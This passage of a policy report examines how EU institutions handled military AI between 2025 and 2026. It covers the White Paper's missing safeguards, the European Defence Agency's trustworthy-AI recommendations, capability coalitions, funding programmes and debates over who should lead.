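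None of these tasks mentions AI by name, though the HEDI campaigns come closest to covering it. In one, soldiers might test several companies' target-recognition systems in the same exercise, and the Agency would then help armed forces fit the best one to equipment they already use. The European Commission did not propose an amount for the campaigns or suggest who should pay. The Agency's operational budget is small, so it could hardly have run several large campaigns without new money.

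Combining demand could be a much bigger job for the Agency, but governments can also buy together through OCCAR, through NATO's procurement agency or under the lead of one country. The Commission also offered to act as a central purchasing body if governments asked.

### The missing safeguards

The White Paper sets no safeguards for military AI. It does not contain the terms "human control", "ethics" or "humanitarian law", and its passage on robot weapons does not discuss who should decide when they fire.

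Before the White Paper appeared, Csernatoni's *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (2024) described a "regulatory void" around military AI and urged the EU to lead an effort to set global standards. In a later analysis, summarised in IntelliNews' *Europe's defence tech push risks outpacing strategy, Carnegie warns*, she wrote that the EU was funding defence technology "without a sufficiently explicit blueprint". PAX's *Peace proofing European Security Policies* (2026) accepts that Europe needs to be strong, but warns against rearming without credible safeguards for human rights, civilian protection and democratic oversight. That warning covers European rearmament as a whole, including AI.

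Defenders of the White Paper can reply that such rules belong elsewhere. The European Commission wrote that each government stays in charge of its own forces, including how they fight and where they are sent, and the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems for much the same reason. International humanitarian law binds European armed forces whether or not a policy paper refers to it. Governments are also discussing military AI in several other forums, and SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes many concurrent international and national initiatives. Verfassungsblog's *The White Paper Within the Institutional Constraints* (2025) also points to political limits, arguing that governments agreed on short-term measures while institutional obstacles and a lack of political will held back anything more permanent.

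National responsibility for defence explains why the Commission did not write rules for using weapons, but it explains less convincingly why the Commission left the subject out altogether. It did not stop the Commission from proposing support for offensive cyber capabilities, which are at least as sensitive. The EU can also attach conditions to its money, and it already bars the EDF and EDIP from funding certain autonomous weapons.

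SAFE, which is a hundred times the size of EDIP, has no such bar. A recital in the SAFE Regulation leaves intact any international law that prohibits particular weapons or technologies, but the Regulation adds no prohibition. A government could therefore use a SAFE loan to buy an autonomous weapon that the EDF could not have helped to develop, as long as the weapon was legal and met the purchasing rules.

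There was little official pressure to add safeguards. The European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body for employers, unions and civil society, endorsed the White Paper by 137 votes to 3 in its opinion *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* (2025). It insisted that all measures comply with the UN Charter and humanitarian law, but did not raise AI.

A sentence on human control in the White Paper might not have achieved much. Küsters and Conradie argue that militaries often meet the requirement for a "human in the loop" in name only. Operators tend to trust the machine's suggestions, cannot see how it reached them, and are under pressure not to object. Küsters and Conradie therefore want international commitments that other countries can verify.

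### The Agency's paper on trustworthy AI

The European Defence Agency's experts had already examined many of the questions that the White Paper left out. Their paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, is dated 9 May 2025, seven weeks after the White Paper, but EU defence ministries had approved it on 9 December 2024, according to Delft University of Technology's record.

The paper lists sixteen authors. Ten worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Three came from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the Agency. Most of the work was voluntary. The companies know how these systems fail, but they also have an interest in how demanding the tests will be.

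The White Paper starts from the AI Act's definition of AI, which leaves out simple software that only follows rules written by people. This is narrower than the definition the Agency settled on in 2019. The White Paper notes that military use would require additions, for example to account for an enemy trying to deceive the system.

The European Defence Agency's paper ends with fourteen recommendations. The main ones concern:

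- **Risk.** A European repository would record known AI risks in defence and ways to reduce them, alongside a common framework for managing risk.
- **Testing.** The Agency already runs a network of more than 300 military test centres, and the authors wanted a list of those suited to AI. They also wanted a standard evaluation for general-purpose models, because a language model that invents facts could ruin a mission plan.
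- **Monitoring during use.** Tests before delivery cannot cover everything that a drone swarm might meet. The authors called for "runtime assurance", meaning checks that continue while the system operates, and for reliable ways to hand authority from a person to a machine.
- **Updates.** An army may need to change a model overnight to deal with a new enemy tactic. Approval would therefore have to work in small steps, at a much faster pace than for civilian products.
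- **Data.** Military data are scarce and often secret, so developers should make more use of synthetic data and of models that need little training data.
- **Foreign dependence.** Shared measures would show how far common software tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch expose Europe to outside control, and the Agency would keep a database of "sovereign" AI technologies.
- **Ethics.** The EU has a checklist for trustworthy civilian AI, known as ALTAI. Defence would get its own version, with training for engineers and procurement staff as well as soldiers.

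This is far more specific than anything on AI in the White Paper, and several of the proposals would give the Agency specific tasks. The paper's treatment of human control is limited, however. It predicts that weapons will become more autonomous, including some with a human "out of the loop", and calls for human oversight in complex situations, but none of its fourteen recommendations would rule out a type of weapon.

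The European Defence Agency presents the paper as "food for thought" that creates no commitment or obligation for member states. The Agency expected some of the proposals to feed into a second version of its AI action plan.

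## Putting the priorities into practice, October 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 EU leaders asked for a plan to carry out the White Paper. The Commission and the High Representative responded on 16 October with the Readiness Roadmap, *Preserving Peace* (European Commission, 2025). It sets dates for the work and expands the seven priority areas to nine by adding ground combat and maritime forces.

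AI still shares an area with cyber and electronic warfare, but the area's name no longer includes quantum computing. The omission seems to have had little effect, since the Agency was listing quantum again by June 2026.

The Readiness Roadmap calls AI "a determining factor" in Europe's ability to produce systems such as drones, satellites and a secure cloud, but contains few plans for it. The Commission's one specific promise on AI is to simplify access to datasets for training and validating "robust, human-centric and trustworthy AI solutions". It sets no date for this, and none of the industrial milestones mentions AI. To measure innovation, the Commission proposed counting defence patents, start-ups and "unicorns" (private companies worth at least a billion dollars), none of which measures how well armies use AI.

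### Austria leads on AI

The Roadmap relies on capability coalitions, which are groups of member states that agree to fill one shared military gap. Each coalition chooses its lead countries, sets objectives and picks joint projects. The Agency has a "central role" in helping the coalitions form, mainly through its expert groups, and the Commission links the coalitions to EU money. The Commission wanted every coalition to have leaders and a plan by the end of March 2026, and projects in every area by the end of June.

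By June all nine areas had lead countries, according to *Countdown to 2030* (2026), an issue of the Agency's magazine, European Defence Matters. Austria leads alone on AI, while six countries lead on air and missile defence. Austria and Denmark lead on quantum, France and Italy on cyber, and Spain and Italy on electronic warfare. The magazine's guide to the coalitions does not name Austria's partners or any AI project.

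The drone coalition is much more visible. In June 2026, a Commission official said that it was "extremely active" and included 28 countries (Gessant, *28 countries taking part in drone coalition*). Governments had submitted nearly €7 billion of drone and counter-drone projects for SAFE loans. Some of that money will presumably pay for AI, because drones need software to navigate and recognise objects, but the accounts will record it as spending on drones.

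Agency official Franck Desit said in the magazine that the nine areas reflect "leaders' political focus of the moment", and his colleague Vedrana Gujic said they are "not a military concept". The 22 priorities of 2023 remain the reference for planning, while the nine areas cover what leaders consider urgent. Gujic said the new categories might have slowed work a little at first but had also brought in money.

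In November 2026 ministers endorsed eight areas for joint work from the latest CARD review, and AI was not one of them. Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026) lists cruise missiles, rocket artillery, long-range air defence missiles, ground robots, protection against drones, early warning from space, air transport and a secure defence cloud. The robots and drone defences will probably need AI, and the cloud could help AI developers if it gives them access to military data from several countries.

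*Europe's Defence Coalitions Need Someone to Own the Outcome*, a November 2026 commentary by Dag Detter for the British defence institute RUSI, argued that a coalition can fail without anyone having to answer for it. EU leaders had called for more work through coalitions shortly before. Detter wanted each capability to have a "lead integrator", a country or body that monitors everything the capability depends on and reports whether it would work in a crisis. For AI, those dependencies would include chips, training data and computing power, most of which defence ministries do not control. Austria's role as lead nation is to coordinate, which Detter regards as a different job from that of a lead integrator.

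Meanwhile, some larger member states have started their own project. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden are joining France to set up an international centre for AI in defence, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The centre is meant to share good practice, anticipate advances in AI and develop practical solutions. An EU coalition on AI could do the same things, but Austria is not among the five countries.

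### The Transformation Roadmap and its case for AI

The European Commission then published the *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025) on 19 November, this time without the High Representative. It does not mention the European Armament Technological Roadmap that the White Paper had promised for 2025, so it does not formally replace it, but it covers many of the same subjects, including AI, quantum and dual-use technology. The White Paper had promised a plan for drawing investment into particular technologies, whereas the Transformation Roadmap mainly aims to help young companies and sets no technical goals for AI.

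The document makes a fuller case for AI than the earlier ones. The Commission calls AI "a strategic driver of military innovation" and says it speeds up decisions, combines data from many sources and keeps soldiers away from danger. It names uses in drones, air defence, precision strikes, command and logistics. This partly answers Stijnman's complaint that the White Paper treated AI as a separate capability. The Commission also argues, without citing evidence, that AI contributes to fewer casualties, presumably meaning among the forces that use it.

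The Roadmap's only figures for AI's effect in battle are in a footnote and come from a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the footnote, autonomous navigation using AI raised the hit probability of drones in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%.

If that is right, the savings are large. An army needs six to seven drones on average for each hit at a hit rate of 15%, but fewer than one and a half at 75%. An army that pays €500 for a basic drone could therefore pay up to €2,500 for one with AI without spending more per hit.

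The footnote omits the CSIS report's title, author and date. It also omits how many flights the figures cover, which drones flew and how heavily Russian forces were jamming them, all of which could change the result a great deal. The figures are best read as a rough estimate for some drones in some conditions. They concern navigation software, which keeps a drone on course when its operator loses the signal. The footnote contains no evidence about software that chooses what to attack.

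The Roadmap's only safeguard for military AI is the phrase "within a human-centric approach", which the Commission does not explain. The phrase could cover both an officer approving every strike and an engineer designing a clearer screen.

### Which promises the EU has kept

| Promise | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for AGILE, a fast innovation programme | March 2026 | Kept, or a few weeks late |
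| Agency advice on spending 10% of procurement on disruptive technologies | June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| First Annual Defence Readiness Report | October 2026 | Kept, but the full text is not public |
| Easier access to AI factories and gigafactories | From 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Guidance on testing, with HEDI | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| European Defence Data Space | 2028 | Not yet due |

AGILE is a pilot programme that would fund defence innovations, with results expected within 6 to 12 months. Document lists from the Austrian Parliament show that the Council's presidency had drafted a first compromise text by 27 April 2026, so the Commission must have made its proposal before then. The Agency presented its preliminary views to the member states in early May.

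The 10% target is the most ambitious of these promises on paper, but it is not binding. The Commission wants to "encourage" member states to spend at least a tenth of their armament procurement budgets on emerging and disruptive technologies, with the Agency advising them on how to buy them. Member states spent €88 billion on new equipment in 2024, so a tenth would have been €8.8 billion, nearly nine times the EDF's programme for 2026. The Commission did not define what counts towards the target, so a ministry that buys a €100 million aircraft with AI in its radar might count the whole price, the cost of the software or nothing.

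AI factories are EU-backed centres that give developers access to supercomputers, and the planned gigafactories would be much larger. The Commission promised to make it easier for defence start-ups to use them but did not reserve any computing time. Companies that train models on secret data may also need more security than a shared civilian site can offer.

The Data Space would give developers a secure source of military data for AI models and for predicting when equipment will fail. The Agency was due to publish a feasibility study by the end of 2025. Its specialists were discussing a similar "data lake" by 2020, so developers will have waited at least eight years even if the Commission keeps to its timetable.

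The testing guidance is meant to help member states write compatible rules for trying out new technology. In related work, the Agency signed an agreement on 5 June 2026 with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which will provide expertise and testing facilities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU defence cooperation deepens as science agency joins forces with defence body*.

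The first readiness report reached defence ministers on 28 September 2026. The Readiness Roadmap had given the job to the Commission and the High Representative, but the Agency wrote the report with their support. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bericht zu Verteidigungsbereitschaft der EU offenbart Lücken* (2026), a story from the German news agency dpa, describes large gaps in air defence, drones and ammunition stocks, and efforts still too weak to meet the 2030 goal. Sebastian Hartmann, a state secretary in the German defence ministry who attended the meeting, pointed to progress in maritime forces, military mobility and land combat. 人民网's *欧盟交出首份防务“体检报告”* (2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, says that the report then went to EU leaders and that its full text is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the Agency assessed AI.

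### How a start-up gets from a grant to a sale

Suppose a small company in Graz writes AI software that keeps a drone on course when jamming blocks its satellite navigation. To sell the software to an army with EU help, the company would have to complete four steps.

| Step | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The Commission, after experts score the bids | The EU budget, through the EDF |
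| Field test | The Agency and the armed forces taking part | Mainly member states, which fund the Agency |
| Approval for military use | National authorities in each buying country | Usually the company or the buyer |
| Purchase | Each defence ministry | The ministry, perhaps with a SAFE loan that its government repays |

The company starts by finding partners in other countries and applying to the European Defence Fund (EDF), which spends 4–8% of its yearly budget on disruptive technologies. Applying has become easier since February 2026, when the Commission reduced the criteria for judging disruptive technology proposals from six to three and cut the proposals' length from 100 pages to 50, according to slides from Austria's research funding agency, FFG (2026). The main call now funds projects of one to two years, whereas the previous limit was four. The law firm CMS lists AI among the fields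 of 62 projects that won close to €1 billion in the EDF's 2024 round.

Once it has a working prototype, the company can apply to join one of the Agency's experimentation campaigns. The Brussels Times reported that HEDI ran one for autonomous systems in Italy in 2025. Soldiers at a campaign might find that the software can navigate over farmland but not over snow, and the company could fix the problem before trying to sell the software.

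The software then needs approval. The AI Act does not cover purely military software, so each country applies its own military rules, and the company may have to repeat tests it has already passed elsewhere. The Commission has promised to propose schemes for countries to recognise each other's certificates.

Finally, a ministry has to want the software. If Austria and Denmark both want it, they could buy it together and ask the Agency to run the purchase, provided the software counts as an off-the-shelf product. The Commission also plans to open an online marketplace by the end of 2026, where ministries could buy directly from EDF-backed companies.

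The company is most likely to fail between the test and the sale, in what the 2024 Strategy called the "commercialisation gap", because it could run out of cash while ministries decide whether to buy. The Commission and the European Investment Bank Group planned a fund of up to €1 billion for growing defence companies, which could help the company survive the wait, but the company would still need customers. Hartmann made the same point about the whole industry in September 2026, when he asked why companies should build capacity if governments do not make clear that they will buy.

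### A larger Agency

EU leaders called for a stronger European Defence Agency (EDA) in October 2025, and defence ministers discussed the first proposals on 1 December (EDA, *EU Member States consider expanding EDA's role in defence cooperation*, 2025). On 12 May 2026, ministers agreed to strengthen the Agency in three steps over three years and approved the first (EDA, 2026).

The first step covers innovation and procurement. HEDI is to become a full innovation centre and run more experimentation campaigns, which the White Paper had proposed without providing funding. A new procurement centre will let the Agency manage several joint purchases at once, but it will handle only services and off-the-shelf equipment, the limit ministers set in 2024. The Agency planned to move existing staff to this work and start recruiting in June. Its announcement describes new structures and more staff but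 no change to its legal mandate, and does not mention AI.

According to Agence Europe, the second and third steps will follow in 2027 and 2028. In November 2026 ministers approved a budget of €78 million for 2027, which Nordic Defence Sector reports as a rise of 8.7%. That rise implies a 2026 budget of about €72 million, slightly more than the €68.6 million in the Agency's budget tables.

### Who should be in charge

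Kaja Kallas, who heads the Agency, has made the strongest case for giving it more power. At its 2026 conference she asked member states for the means to "lead, not just facilitate", according to The Brussels Times' *Kallas calls for European Defence Agency leadership in EU defence* (2026). She also wanted it to become "a true EU hub of defence innovation" that supports AI and other technologies. Some smaller countries have practical reasons to agree. Helen McEntee, Ireland's defence minister, told the Agency's magazine that no state can efficiently develop capabilities such as autonomous systems on its own. Joint purchases of standard equipment are particularly valuable to smaller nations, according to the magazine.

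Even supporters promise that governments will stay in control. André Denk, the Agency's chief executive, said that the May decision kept member states "firmly in the driving seat", and McEntee describes Ireland's approach as partnership rather than dependence. The case for national control is strongest where governments must answer for how their forces use a weapon, and AI makes that responsibility harder to share. The case is weaker for procurement. According to the Agency's figures, joint procurement reached 24% of defence investment in 2025, up from 2022 but well short of the Readiness Roadmap's target of 40% by the end of 2027.

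Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's defence committee, blames governments for protecting their own arms industries and wants Parliament to press them to "think as Europeans". Her argument favours the Commission's route, because Parliament helps to write the laws and budgets behind the Commission's programmes but has no vote on the Agency's Steering Board. The Commission also has far more money to offer a start-up, but it has no army to test or buy the product. The Agency is closer to the national governments that have armies.

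### The next long-term budget

The Commission's funding lead would grow under its proposal for the EU's 2028–2034 budget. A new European Competitiveness Fund would include €131 billion for defence and space, or nearly €19 billion a year, compared with about €1 billion for the EDF in 2026. Horizon Europe, the EU's €175 billion research programme, would open to dual-use projects. The Readiness Roadmap gives no separate figure for defence AI in either.

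*Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, suggests what such money might need to cover. European armed forces have adopted AI unevenly and depend on the United States. The brief argues that they must be able to use AI, especially advanced models, without American help. That would require a European AI industry as well as defence projects. ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) warns that Europe could fall behind in military AI despite its ambitions for autonomy.

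Member states and Parliament must agree on the budget before any of this money is available, and the Commission wants the new funds ready by the end of 2027. That would leave three years to meet the 2030 deadline, which already looks doubtful. A leaked draft of the Commission's 2027 work programme paints a "troubling picture" of the EU's defence goals for the end of the decade, according to Euronews' *Europe's rearmament faces a reality check, leaked EU document reveals* (2026).
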